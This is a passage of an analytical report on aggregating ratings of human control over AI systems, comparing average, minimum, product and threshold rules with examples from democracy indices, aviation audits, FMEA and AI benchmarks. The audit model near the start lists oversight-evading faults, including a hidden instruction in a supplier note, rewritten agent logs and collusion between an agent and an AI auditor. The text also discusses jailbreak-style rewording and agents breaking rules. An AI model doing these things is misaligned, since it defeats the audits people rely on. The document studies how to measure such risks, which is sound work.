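The chance of reporting is 0%, 60%, 90% or 100% for principal grades 0 to 3. The chance of catching a fault is about 10%, 29%, 51% or 86% for substrate grades 0 to 3, except that some faults are certain to be caught if the audit has the right tools. The evidence gate is 1 if the records are good enough to reveal the fault and 0 otherwise.

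The four types of fault are a hidden instruction in a supplier's note that stops the agent from flagging a problem, a duplicate invoice with altered payment details, a rewritten agent log, and secret coordination between the agent and an AI auditor. The last two require an evidence grade of at least 2 to pass the gate. Worst-case assurance is the audit's result for the type of fault it handles worst, which is the type an adversary would choose. An audit with a grade of 2 on every component has a worst-case assurance of 0.9 × 0.509 × 1, or 45.8%.

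To find out whether a rule overstates assurance, Ghanem and Al-Bander put both its scores and the worst-case assurance on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared them. The results for the three main rules were:

| Rule | Overstates assurance | Understates assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 92.2% of combinations | 4.7% |
| Minimum | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Product | 15.6% | 34.4% |

The other two rules were a weighted sum and an all-or-nothing rule, which gives 1 to an audit with full marks and 0 to every other audit. The weighted sum overstated assurance in 90.6% of combinations. The all-or-nothing rule never overstated assurance but understated it in 35.9% of combinations.

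The three main rules rank audits by worst-case assurance almost equally well, with rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.71, as reported earlier. But the average is usually too high if read as a level of assurance, by a median of a third of the scale. In 39 of the 64 combinations, the average is above zero even though worst-case assurance in the model is zero.

The minimum and the product each misstate assurance in exactly half of the combinations, but the minimum overstates it more often and the product understates it more often. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore don't claim that rarely overstating assurance is enough to justify the minimum. They keep it because of the weakest-link argument, because it understates assurance less often than the other rules that rarely overstate it, and because it is easy to read. A minimum of 1 means that at least one component has a grade of 1, while the reader has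 to work out what a product of 9 means.

Nine of the minimum's 17 overstatements, and nine of the product's ten, occur in audits with an evidence grade of 1 and no grade of 0. Such an audit has no worst-case assurance in the model, because two types of fault can't pass the evidence gate. The problem with the third premise recurs here, because an evidence grade of 1 is worth no more than a 0 against those faults, whereas a principal grade of 1 is worth much more than a 0.

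The model also favours non-additive rules because its outcome is a product with a gate, so a zero on one factor cancels the others by assumption. If each component had covered a separate share of the faults, the average would have done better. The comparison shows which rules fit when the components multiply, but not whether they multiply in real audits.

The result also depends on the parameters. In the model, people who audit their own work never report a fault. If they instead report 20% of the faults they catch, the average ranks audits by worst-case assurance better than the minimum does (rank correlation of 0.68 versus 0.58).

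Audits with the same minimum grade can differ greatly in worst-case assurance. When the minimum is 1, assurance ranges from 0%, for a regulator-appointed auditor with grade 1 for evidence and 3 for the other two components, to 51.6%, for an internal team with grade 1 for principal independence and 3 for the other two. The internal team also does better than an audit with grade 2 on every component, which has 45.8%, even though the internal team's minimum is lower. In this model, strength in one component can sometimes make up for weakness in another.

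Even so, an improvement that leaves the minimum unchanged sometimes deserves no credit. If an audit starts with a grade of 1 on every component, raising either principal or substrate independence to 3 adds nothing to its worst-case assurance, while raising evidence independence to 3 adds 17.4 percentage points. The minimum stays at 1 in all three cases, which is correct for the first two improvements but wrong for the third.

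### Worst case within items, average across them

An index can use the minimum at one level and the average at another. The public dashboard in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) does this to score AI models on four risks from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model.

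The researchers tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. They rewrote each item in several ways, for example by paraphrasing it, making formal language casual, or asking the model to reconsider its answer. They also put the request into a realistic work scenario with instructions and documents. The dashboard's worst-case view takes each item's lowest score across these versions, then averages those scores.

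The first premise of the weakest-link argument is convincing here, because a person who wants harmful help can keep rewording a request until one version works. All 18 scores were lower in the worst-case view, by 14.8 to 36.6 points. Four of the models show how much the drop can vary:

| Model | Average score | Worst-case score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.1 |
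| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 49.3 | 23.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |

Gemma, Qwen and Llama have almost the same average, but Llama's worst-case score is about 14 points below the other two. Llama's bad answers are spread over more items, so fewer items have good answers in every version.

Any model that isn't perfectly consistent will have a lower worst-case score than average score. Suppose a model responds safely to each version of a request 90% of the time, and its failures are independent. With five versions, it responds safely to all of them for only 59% of requests, and with ten versions for only 35%. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only if the tests use the same number and kinds of versions. Even then, the scores may be too high, since an attacker could try many more versions.

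Averaging the items brings compensation back, because good behaviour on one risk can offset bad behaviour on another. In the dashboard's overview of nine companies, Anthropic has the highest overall score, 73.5, which is the average of its scores for the four risks. A company that scored 0 for loss of control and 100 for each of the other three would average 75 and rank first.

Using the minimum across the four risks would prevent this, but manipulation would then determine the overall score of seven of the nine companies. The rewritten items are also least reliable for manipulation. Emmerson and colleagues had a human rater check 24 rewritten items for each risk, and only 67% of the manipulation items still tested the same harm as the original, compared with 79% to 96% for the other risks. The low manipulation scores might mean that models are especially weak on this risk, or that the items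 are harder or less accurate, and the companies' overall scores would depend on which is true.

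## Minimum thresholds and ordered conditions

Under the weakest-link rule, the lowest rating sets the score even when all the ratings are good. A threshold rule uses a low rating only to decide whether a system passes. Index builders can then rank the passing systems another way or leave them unranked.

There are three main designs. With separate pass marks, a system passes only if every component reaches its own minimum. With pass marks followed by an average, the index builder removes the systems that fail and ranks the rest by their average rating. With a ladder, the conditions come in a fixed order, and a system's level is the number of conditions it meets before the first one it fails.

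| System | Ratings (*o*, *r*, *c*) | Average | Minimum of 0.4 on each | Minimum of 0.55 on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63 | Fails on contestability | Fails on contestability |
| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | Passes | Passes |
| C | 0.95, 0.95, 0.5 | 0.80 | Passes | Fails on contestability |

An official who buys the passing system with the highest average rating would choose C if the minimum is 0.4, or any other value up to 0.5. If the minimum is 0.55, only B passes, so the official would buy B. No system passes if the minimum is above 0.6.

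If each system that meets the minimums is scored by averaging its ratings, high ratings can still compensate for low ones. With a minimum of 0.4, a system rated 1, 1 and 0.4 averages 0.80 and ranks above one rated 0.75 on all three.

If all the pass marks are equal, passing every component is the same as having a weakest-link score at or above that mark. But the marks can differ, and each can use its component's own units. For example, an agency might have to catch 90% of planted errors and decide appeals within 30 days. The ratings then don't have to be comparable across components, which the weakest-link rule requires.

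### Freedom House's electoral democracies

Freedom House calls a country an electoral democracy if it scores at least 7 of 12 points for electoral process, 20 of 40 for political rights overall, and 30 of 60 for civil liberties. This label is separate from its Free, Partly Free and Not Free statuses. Freedom House added the civil liberties minimum in the 2018 edition, and explains that a democratic electoral system needs some respect for the rule of law and for freedoms such as assembly, as well as fair balloting.

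The imaginary country described earlier, which is rated Free despite having no real elections, fails this test because it scores 0 of 12 for electoral process. Conversely, a country with exactly 7, 20 and 30 points is an electoral democracy but only Partly Free.

However, each minimum applies to a sum, so high scores on some questions can still make up for low scores on others. The 12 points for electoral process come from three questions, about the election of the head of government, the election of the legislature, and the electoral laws. A country could score 0, 4 and 3 on these and reach 7, so in principle a country governed by a hereditary ruler could count as an electoral democracy. Full marks for the rule of law and for personal rights add up to 32 points, so a country could reach the civil liberties minimum without any freedom of expression or assembly, although assembly is one of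 the freedoms that the minimum is meant to reflect.

Such cases are unlikely because the questions overlap. But a control index that sets a minimum for "oversight capacity" would have the same gap if that rating were itself a sum of other ratings. An agency with good logs and alert staff could then reach the minimum without a working stop button.

### Minimum criteria in the Bertelsmann index

The Bertelsmann Transformation Index (BTI) covers 137 countries that are not yet fully consolidated democracies and market economies. The German foundation that publishes it combines expert ratings into rankings. It also classifies each country as a democracy or an autocracy, and a country that falls short on one essential criterion can lose its status as a democracy.

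In Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2012 Democracy Report* (2012), countries failed to qualify as democracies for different reasons. Thailand, Bhutan and Pakistan failed because their elected leaders had too little effective power to govern, and Venezuela because of problems with the separation of powers. The Democratic Republic of Congo lacked adequate administration and a sufficient state monopoly on force. Polity2, by contrast, gives collapsed states a middling score.

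More recently, the foundation reclassified Georgia and Serbia as autocracies because of serious electoral manipulation. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *More autocracies worldwide but democratic resistance is growing* reports that elections fall below minimum democratic standards in 54% of the countries assessed. Readers can tell from a failed minimum standard what went wrong, which they could not tell from a fall in an average.

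The BTI's scale also makes it easier to say what a minimum means. Experts rate each indicator from 1 to 10, and Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2026 Codebook for Country Assessments* (2024) gives them written descriptions for 10, 7, 4 and 1. For the separation of powers, 7 means that checks and balances function despite occasional interference, while 4 means that they exist formally but one branch has largely undermined them. It is much easier to debate whether a country can score 4 on this scale and still count as a democracy than whether it can do so with 0.43 on a statistical index.

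### Combining an index with separate minimums

*Regimes of the World (RoW)* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, 2018) sorts countries into four classes. Every country that doesn't meet the conditions in the table is a closed autocracy.

| Class | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections for the executive and the legislature, each rated above 1 on a scale from 0 to 4 |
| Electoral democracy | Multiparty elections, and free and fair elections, each rated above 2; Electoral Democracy Index above 0.5 |
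| Liberal democracy | The conditions for electoral democracy; predictable law enforcement, and access to justice for men and for women, each rated above 3; liberal component above 0.8 |

The Electoral Democracy Index lets high ratings on some components partly offset low ratings on others, so a country could score above 0.5 without real multiparty elections. Lührmann and colleagues therefore also require minimum ratings for elections.

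In practice, these minimums seldom change the result. Kasuya and Mori (2021), in *Re-examining thresholds of continuous democracy measures*, found that the 0.5 cut-off alone determines 99.9% of classifications of countries as democracies or autocracies from 1900 to 2019. Presumably, countries with badly flawed elections usually have other weaknesses that already keep the index low. The extra minimums have little downside, though, and an AI system designed to score well on an index could be the kind of unusual case they are meant to catch.

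The additional minimums for liberal democracy made more difference. An earlier version without them counted Hungary and Tunisia as liberal democracies in 2016, and the United States before the civil rights improvements of the 1960s. In March 2026, V-Dem still applied minimums to the same ratings of law enforcement and access to justice.

### Where should the cut-off be?

Lührmann and colleagues call their 0.5 cut-off "admittedly arbitrary". Other ways of classifying democracies have the same problem. They cite a study by Bogaards that found at least 14 ways of using Freedom House ratings to classify democracies and at least 18 ways of using Polity scores.

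To find out what the usual cut-offs mean, Kasuya and Mori used three datasets that classify countries as democracies or not by explicit conditions, such as an elected executive and legislature. They calculated how often each possible cut-off on an index agreed with those datasets. The best match was 0.39 for the Electoral Democracy Index and 5 for Polity, where the usual cut-off is 6. For Freedom House's old average rating, on which lower numbers mean more freedom, it was 3.5 instead of the usual 2.5.

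This shows that the usual cut-off of 0.5 is stricter than the minimal definitions, not that it is wrong. Someone who wants only the minimum should use a lower one. With a cut-off of 0.39, though, a country with full marks on everything else could pass with only about 0.03 for clean elections, so the separate minimums for elections would matter much more.

Builders of a control index could calibrate a pass mark in the same way. Experts would first decide, from written conditions, whether people control each of a hundred systems. The builders would then choose the cut-off that best reproduces those decisions. Any mistakes in the conditions would carry over to the pass mark, but readers would know what it stands for.

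### A ladder of electoral conditions

*A Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy* (Skaaning, Gerring and Bartusevičius, 2015) uses six mostly factual yes-or-no questions, arranges the answers in seven levels, and avoids numerical cut-offs almost entirely.

| Level | What the country has |
|---|---|
| 0 | No elections |
| 1 | Elections with one party or no parties |
| 2 | Multiparty elections for the legislature |
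| 3 | Multiparty elections for the legislature and the executive |
| 4 | Elections that are also minimally competitive, meaning the opposition could win |
| 5 | All of that, with full suffrage for men or for women |
| 6 | All of that, with universal suffrage |

A country gets the highest level for which it meets that level's condition and all the lower ones. If a coup abolishes elections, the country falls to level 0, even if its law still gives every adult the vote.

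Unlike Polity scores, the levels have fixed meanings. Level 4 always means competitive elections without full suffrage for either sex. Switzerland before women got the vote fits level 5, although Polity gives it full marks. However, the ladder ignores any conditions after the first one a country fails, so it reduces the 64 combinations that six yes-or-no answers allow in principle to seven levels.

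Counting later conditions only when the earlier ones are met is reasonable if the later ones are worthless without them. Skaaning and colleagues argue that the right to vote means nothing unless elections can change who governs. In their view, Soviet Russia was no more democratic than Russia before the revolution, even though it introduced universal male suffrage, and North Korea would hardly become less democratic if it took the vote away from some citizens.

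The order is more debatable when they rank nineteenth-century Britain, with restricted suffrage but some competition, above present-day Rwanda, where everyone can vote but elections are not competitive. A Rwandan's vote may be useless, but about 91% of British adults had no vote at all even after the reform of 1832. Britain ranks higher on whether a government can lose an election, but not clearly higher on whether ordinary people can remove it. This is another example of Chin and colleagues' point that control is always relative to who has it.

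The same dispute would arise over a ladder for AI. Suppose each step requires a rating of 0.55.

| Order of the steps | Level of A | Level of B | Level of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight capacity, reversibility, contestability | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Contestability, oversight capacity, reversibility | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Someone who sees appeals as a final check on a well-run office would choose the first order, while someone who thinks nothing else counts until people affected by a decision can challenge it would choose the second. Each component has some use without the other, since staff can correct errors that nobody appeals and appeals can reveal errors that staff miss. A ladder of the three main components therefore requires a judgment about priorities, and an index builder without one should use separate pass marks instead.

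### Aviation safety: a percentage and a pass mark

Aviation authorities use both an average and pass-or-fail judgments. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well countries supervise their airlines and airports. ICAO's *Indicator Catalogue 1.001* defines "effective implementation" as a percentage that measures a country's capability for safety oversight. Aviatize, an aviation software company, gives the formula as the number of satisfactory answers to audit questions divided by the number of applicable questions. ICAO can also identify a "significant safety concern" separately, so a serious problem can be visible even if it barely lowers the percentage.

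The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also checks whether foreign regulators meet ICAO's standards, but gives only two ratings. According to FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, a country gets the failing rating, Category 2, if inspectors find one or more listed deficiencies, such as a lack of necessary laws or regulations. FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* lists the eight elements assessed, which include legislation, operating regulations, staff training and surveillance.

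A country that did perfectly on seven of the eight elements but lacked the necessary operating regulations would average 87.5% if the elements counted equally, but it would still be in Category 2. The percentage is useful for measuring progress, but the FAA has to decide whether the country's airlines may expand in the United States.

The consequences of failing are limited. The FAA gave Costa Rica a passing rating in 1996 and moved it to Category 2 after a reassessment that began in October 2018. Costa Rican airlines could keep their existing services to the United States but could not start new ones. Similarly, after a narrow failure on a control index, an agency could be allowed to keep using an AI system for its present tasks but not extend it to others.

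A simple pass mark also doesn't show how badly a country failed. The FAA used to distinguish "conditional" from "unacceptable" oversight, but it merged the two ratings in 2000. A country with a single deficiency now gets the same rating as one with almost no oversight, and distinguishing them requires a measure like ICAO's percentage.

### Keeping safety out of the average

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses two benchmarks to rate 15 models on four dimensions of reliability. Consistency means repeated attempts at a task give similar results. Robustness means the agent can handle rephrased instructions and faulty tools. Predictability means the agent's stated confidence matches its success. Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules, such as a ban on deleting data, and how much harm results.

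Their overall score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because the worst harms are rare, and an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%.

The arithmetic supports them. Their safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of the violations)

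where the most serious violations have a severity of 1. An agent that commits one of these in 1% of tasks scores 0.99 for safety. If it scores 0.80 on each of the other dimensions, including safety would raise its overall score from 0.80 to 0.85.

A minimum for the safety score would not fully solve the problem, because that score is also an average. Minor violations have a severity of 0.25, so an agent that commits them in 4% of tasks gets the same 0.99 as the agent that commits a catastrophic violation in 1%. A separate limit on the share of tasks with catastrophic violations would distinguish them.

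Rabanser and colleagues impose a hard constraint against any deterioration in the safety metrics. Read literally, this constraint compares an agent with earlier results, so a new agent could pass by being no worse than a dangerous predecessor. Someone deciding whether to deploy the new agent would also need a fixed minimum.

### Deciding without a total score

*R-BED* uses eight rules to determine whether a system may be deployed, without combining its eight measures of an agent's behaviour into a total. Evaluators set a threshold for each claim about the system before testing it, and an excellent result on one claim cannot make up for failure on another.

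A claim about a failure rate counts as supported only if the highest plausible rate is within the threshold. In an example with invented data, an AI agent handles refunds, and evaluators try to force it to pay out more than the limit. At most 10% of attempts may succeed. None of the first 25 does, but the true rate could still be as high as 13.7%, so the claim remains unresolved. After the developers add an independent check, none of 60 new attempts succeeds. The highest plausible rate falls to 6.0%, and the claim is supported. Stricter thresholds need far more testing. Evaluators need 2,995 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

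The agent still can't go into general use because nobody has evidence from real operation that it never completes an unauthorized refund. The rules instead allow a trial on 5% of customer requests for 30 days, with controls that block the known ways it could cause harm. Options between full approval and rejection make the cut-off less abrupt.

*R-BED* also contains a ladder for safeguards:

- **Present:** the safeguard exists and someone has recorded it.
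- **Designed:** reviewers have confirmed that the AI cannot get around it and that it fails safely.
- **Observed:** tests show that it meets thresholds set in advance.
- **Verified:** someone independent has checked the test evidence.

This order is easier to defend than a ranking of the three control components, because each step strengthens the evidence for the same safeguard. Polish employment advisers' power to override their algorithm would have been "present" but probably not "observed". A safeguard against a high-consequence failure must reach at least "observed" before the evaluators can rely on it.

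The framework is still a proposal. Its rules can block a system when evidence is missing, but no study has tested whether they lead to better decisions. A system could also meet every rule if the evaluators chose poor tests.

### Cases close to the cut-off and far below it

A small difference in a rating can change the result under any threshold rule. With a minimum of 0.5 for contestability, System C passes and ranks first among the passing systems, but it would fail if its contestability rating dropped to 0.49.

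Lührmann and colleagues deal with this by marking uncertain cases. Macedonia's electoral index was 0.53 in 2016, just enough for a democracy, but the plausible range went down to 0.48, so they placed it at the "lower bound" of electoral democracy. Poland lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2013 when one rating, for predictable law enforcement, fell below 3, but they marked it as borderline because the top of that rating's plausible range was still above 3. By 2016, almost 30% of countries were in one of these uncertain groups, and 12% were on the border between democracy and autocracy.

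Marking borderline cases is better than pretending to be certain, but an official who must approve or reject a system still needs a rule for deciding them. If wrongly approving a system could do irreversible harm, the official should require the lower end of the range to reach the minimum, a test that Macedonia would fail.

**A mistaken condition does more damage in a threshold rule than in an average.** The dataset by Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland counts a country as a democracy only if power has changed hands under the electoral rules that brought the incumbent to office. Lührmann and colleagues point out that this rule classified Botswana, South Africa and Namibia as autocracies for every year covered, because one party kept winning. In an average, the lack of a change of power would have taken away only part of these countries' scores. Index builders should therefore set minimums only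 for components they are confident are necessary.

Systems far below a minimum get no credit for improving unless they reach it. If the agency behind System A raises contestability from 0.1 to 0.39, many more claimants may get wrong decisions changed, but the system still fails a minimum of 0.4. The agency behind System C could let contestability fall from 0.5 to 0.4 and still pass. Averaging each passing system's ratings gives C's agency some reason not to do this, since C's score would drop from 0.80 to 0.77, but A still gets no credit for its improvement.

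Index builders can reduce this problem by also ranking the failing systems, in a separate list below the passing ones. System A's average would rise from 0.63 to 0.73 and it could move up that list, but it could not overtake B or C until its appeals process reached the minimum.

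## Expert ratings: scales, errors and how much the rule matters

All of these rules treat a rating such as 0.6 as a measurement, but most ratings start as a judgment that one system is better than another, and someone assigns the numbers afterwards. For instance, the four contestability levels, from "failing" to "strong", are ordered but have no defined distances between them. Ratings can also be wrong, and how an error affects the score depends on the rule.

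### What each rule assumes about the numbers

A weighted average counts a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 the same as a rise from 0.5 to 0.6, so equal distances on the scale have to represent equal improvements. A product depends on ratios, so it halves whether a rating drops from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.2 to 0.1. This makes sense only if zero means that the property is absent. The minimum needs neither equal distances nor a true zero, but its levels have to match across components, which was already a problem with the grades for audits. Separate pass marks require the least, because each one only divides its own component's ratings into high enough and too low.

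Suppose experts agree only that System A has the worst appeals process, C a better one and B the best. Any three increasing numbers can represent that ranking. The table below changes only the numbers for contestability and holds those for oversight capacity and reversibility fixed.

| Contestability of A, C and B | Average of A | Average of B | Average of C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 (original) | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.80 | C, A, B |
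| 0.1, 0.6, 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.83 | C, B, A |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.70 | B, C, A |

B moves from last to first, although no expert has changed their mind. C is better than A on every component, so no recoding can put A ahead of C. The average can produce all three of the remaining orders. The geometric mean is a little steadier, ranking the systems C, B, A under the first two codings and B, C, A under the last.

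### Which rules survive a change of scale

In *Meaningful environmental indices*, the economists Ebert and Welsch (2004) call an index meaningful if no permissible change of scale can alter the ranking it gives. They worked out which rules meet this condition.

In *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, Welsch uses Dutch pollution data to show that whether an average rises or falls can depend on the units. Between 1980 and 1985, sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The average fell from 258 to 255, so pollution seems to have declined. If phosphorus is measured in units a tenth as large, the average rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean falls with either unit, from 253.5 to 249.0 with the original and from 801.6 to 787.4 with the smaller one. The choice of unit isn't always trivial. Phosphorus does about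 ten times as much damage per ton as nitrogen, so expressing it in nitrogen equivalents would also multiply its figures by about ten and make the average rise.

The permissible rules depend on what an index builder could change without changing the meaning of the ratings:

| What the builder may change | Example | Rules whose rankings survive |
|---|---|---|
| Zero point and unit, separately for each component | Temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit | Only a ranking by one component alone |
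| Zero point separately, unit only for all components together | Gains in a common unit from different starting points | Weighted sum |
| Unit separately, with a fixed zero | Masses in pounds or kilograms | Geometric mean |
| Unit only for all components together, with a fixed zero | Several sums of money in one currency | Power means and some other rules |

These results assume that the score changes smoothly and that an improvement never lowers it. If one component has a true zero and another doesn't, only a ranking by a single component is unaffected by how the scales are set. This is a problem for water quality indices that combine temperature with pollutant loads. A control score could easily have the same mixture if it measured oversight capacity by a detection rate and contestability on a statistical scale with no natural zero.

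Ratings that only give an order carry less information than temperatures, so adding or multiplying them isn't meaningful when each component has its own scale. Taking the minimum is still meaningful if experts rate all the components on the same set of ordered levels.

The theorem no longer limits the choice of rule if nothing about the scale is arbitrary. Welsch notes that scientists can add phosphorus to nitrogen because they know how much damage each does. Similarly, if 0.9 for oversight capacity means that staff catch nine errors in ten, rescaling or shifting that score would make it wrong. Contestability is harder to put on such a scale. Index builders could use the share of wrong decisions that appeals overturn, but that leaves out the power to challenge a decision that turns out to be correct.

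Meaningfulness in this sense is also only a technical property. Welsch acknowledges that the geometric mean may allow more compensation than a policymaker thinks appropriate. For example, the Human Development Index uses a geometric mean, so its rankings don't depend on units, but it implied a value of 51 cents for a year of life in Zimbabwe.

### A warning from engineering

Engineers have multiplied ordinal ratings for decades in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a standard method for deciding which possible faults in a product to fix first. They rate each fault from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs, and how hard it is to detect. They then multiply the three ratings to get the risk priority number, which is higher for more urgent faults.

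Suppose a brake failure gets 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection, and a badly fitting door gets 3, 3 and 4. Multiplying the ratings gives 40 for the brake failure and 36 for the door. If the engineers number the same ten steps from 0 to 9 instead, the scores become 9 × 1 × 1 = 9 and 2 × 2 × 3 = 12, and the door becomes more urgent than the brakes.

Unequal steps between ratings also cause problems. On a typical automotive scale, an occurrence rating of 2 stands for about one failure in a million, 3 for one in 100,000, 9 for one in 20 and 10 for one in 10. Moving from 2 to 3 therefore means ten times as many failures but raises the risk priority number by only 50%, while moving from 9 to 10 doubles the failures and raises the number by 11%.

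The result looks more precise than it is. Multiplying three whole numbers from 1 to 10 gives scores from 1 to 1,000, but only 120 different scores are possible, so a gap between two scores may contain no possible score.

Multiplication is fine if the engineers use actual quantities. The expected loss is the failure rate times the share of failures that inspectors miss times the cost of each failure. When such figures aren't available, a table can assign a priority to each combination of ratings without any arithmetic. In 2019, a joint handbook from American and German car industry bodies replaced the risk priority number with a table that sorts combinations into high, medium and low priority. A control index could also use a table. With four levels on each of three components, experts would have to judge 64 combinations, and each judgment would be open to challenge.

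### How V-Dem turns experts' answers into estimates

V-Dem has over 5,000 contributing experts, according to Coppedge and colleagues. Typically, five or more of them answer the same question about a country by choosing a category on a scale such as 0 to 4. V-Dem then uses a statistical model to estimate quantities from these answers, rather than treating the categories themselves as quantities.

The model assumes that each country has a true level, *z*, which experts perceive with some error, and that each expert has personal cut-offs between the categories. The chance that an expert chooses category *k* or lower is

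Φ(*t*ₖ − *b* × *z*)

where *t*ₖ is that expert's cut-off above category *k*, *b* is the expert's reliability, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. Take a country with a true level of 0.5 and two experts with a reliability of 1. The lenient one has a cut-off of 0 between categories 2 and 3, and the strict one has a cut-off of 1. The lenient expert will choose 3 or higher 69% of the time and the strict one 31% of the time, although they see the same country equally well.

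V-Dem needs experts to rate some of the same things so that it can tell whether a low rating reflects a strict expert or a badly governed country. It asks some experts to rate several countries and uses anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary countries that many experts rate. V-Dem's model gives more weight to experts whose answers fit the overall pattern. It produces a best estimate and a range for each country and year, and the range is wider where experts are few or disagree.

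This method estimates the gaps between categories from data instead of assuming they are equal. It doesn't supply a true zero, so it supports adding ratings better than multiplying them. It also can't remove a bias that all the experts share, and it will treat a lone expert who is right as unreliable.

Vignettes would be the easiest part to copy for a control score. If three raters each rate different AI systems, nobody can tell whether a low rating reflects weak human control or a harsh rater. If all three also rate the same ten vignettes describing imaginary systems, a rater who consistently scores 0.2 below the others will stand out.

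More raters help only to the extent that their errors differ. Canen and Chakraborty (2025), in *Measuring Democracy Using the Wisdom of the Crowds*, show that a larger and more diverse group, including non-experts, can outperform a small pool of experts. For *n* raters with the same typical error *s* and a correlation *ρ* between their errors, the typical error of their average is

*s* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *n*)

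Five experts with individual errors of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5 between those errors have a joint error of 0.077. A hundred lay observers with individual errors twice as large but a correlation of only 0.05 have a joint error of 0.049. If the lay observers all read the same news coverage and the correlation rises to 0.3, their joint error becomes 0.111 and the experts do better.

### Errors under the average, minimum and product

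Suppose a system is equally good on three components and each rating has an independent, normally distributed error. The average of the ratings is unbiased, and its typical error is 58% of a single rating's. The minimum tends to be too low because it is the rating of whichever component the raters underrated most. On average, it is about 0.85 standard deviations below the truth with three components and 1.54 with ten.

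If measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, System B (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) has an expected minimum of about 0.52. System C (0.95, 0.95, 0.5) has an expected minimum of almost exactly 0.5, since errors rarely make one of its high ratings the lowest. Measurement error therefore tends to lower the scores of balanced systems under the minimum rule. Adding 0.085 to every score wouldn't fix this, because C's score needs no correction.

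The next table shows how often noisy ratings would put the first system ahead of the second, assuming the original ratings are correct and ignoring the scale's limits at 0 and 1.

| Comparison | Under the average | Under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| C ahead of A | 98% | Over 99% |
| C ahead of B | 99% | 45% |
| A ahead of B | 66% | Under 1% |

The minimum ranks B above C when the ratings are true, but only 55% of the time when they are noisy, which is little better than chance. The average orders B and C reliably even with noisy ratings. However, noise makes it reverse its own ranking of A and B about a third of the time, while the minimum orders that pair reliably.

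An error's effect on a product depends on its size relative to the rating. For System A (0.9, 0.9, 0.1), an error of 0.1 is 11% of the rating for oversight capacity but 100% of the rating for contestability. If all three ratings have errors of that size, contestability accounts for about 98% of the variance in the product. Taking the cube root doesn't change that share. If A's true contestability is 0.01 instead of 0.1, its geometric mean falls from 0.43 to 0.20, and if it is 0.2, the geometric mean rises to 0.55. The average stays between 0.60 and 0.67. An index builder who uses a product should therefore spend most of the rating budget on the lowest ratings, where careful rechecking will make the score more accurate than it would elsewhere.

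### Errors that move together

So far we have assumed that the errors in different components are independent. They often aren't, because the same people rate several components or the same test produces several measurements.

Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, study a score that combines an AI model's accuracy, explainability and robustness. All three measurements come from one test sample, so an unusual sample can shift them together. To capture this, they use a paired bootstrap, drawing 2,000 random samples with replacement from the test cases and recalculating all three measurements on each.

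One illustration multiplies the scores of two credit-scoring models tested on the same 300 loan applicants. The scores are 0.913 and 0.906, and their product is 0.827. The errors in the two scores have a correlation of 0.71, and with that included, the product's 95% confidence interval is 0.787 to 0.867. Treating the errors as independent would give an interval of 0.796 to 0.857, which is 23.6% too narrow.

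The figure comes from a formula for *n* equally uncertain components that affect the score equally. If the average correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the true interval is √(1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*) times as wide as one that assumes independent errors. For two scores with a correlation of 0.71, this factor is 1.31, so the interval that assumes independence is too narrow by 1 − 1/1.31, or about 0.236 of the true width. If the pass mark were 0.79, the narrow interval would lie entirely above it and the pair would pass, but the correct interval includes 0.79, so the result is undecided.

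The effect isn't always this large. In a simulated AI agent with a check before each action and another afterwards, ignoring covariance made the interval 11.0% too narrow. For the compliance scores of single models on the credit data, the intervals ranged from 1.3% too narrow to 3.1% too wide. Some of the correlations there were negative, and their sign depended on how the researchers disturbed the data to test robustness. Independence is therefore a bad default, because assuming it can make intervals either too narrow or too wide. In simulations, 95% intervals that ignored covariance contained the true value between 80% and nearly 100% of the time, compared with 94% to 97% for the paired method.

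Errors in a rater's component scores for human control are likely to be positively correlated, since someone who is impressed by an agency may rate everything about it generously. With three components and a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the average should be 1.41 times as wide as it would be if the errors were independent. Sokolov and colleagues use the same formula to derive a limit on the correlations. With three components, every pair of errors must have a correlation of 0.117 or less to guarantee that assuming independence understates the width by no more than 10%.

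Errors lower the minimum less when they are shared, meaning that raters who underrate one component tend to underrate the others. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the expected shortfall falls from 0.85 to 0.60 standard deviations. If one component is clearly the lowest, errors in the others don't affect the minimum. But when two components are nearly tied, the standard ways of calculating an interval for the minimum become unreliable. Sokolov and colleagues found that two common methods differed by 23% to 27% in such a case, and they recommend looking at the intervals for the separate components.

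### Missing ratings

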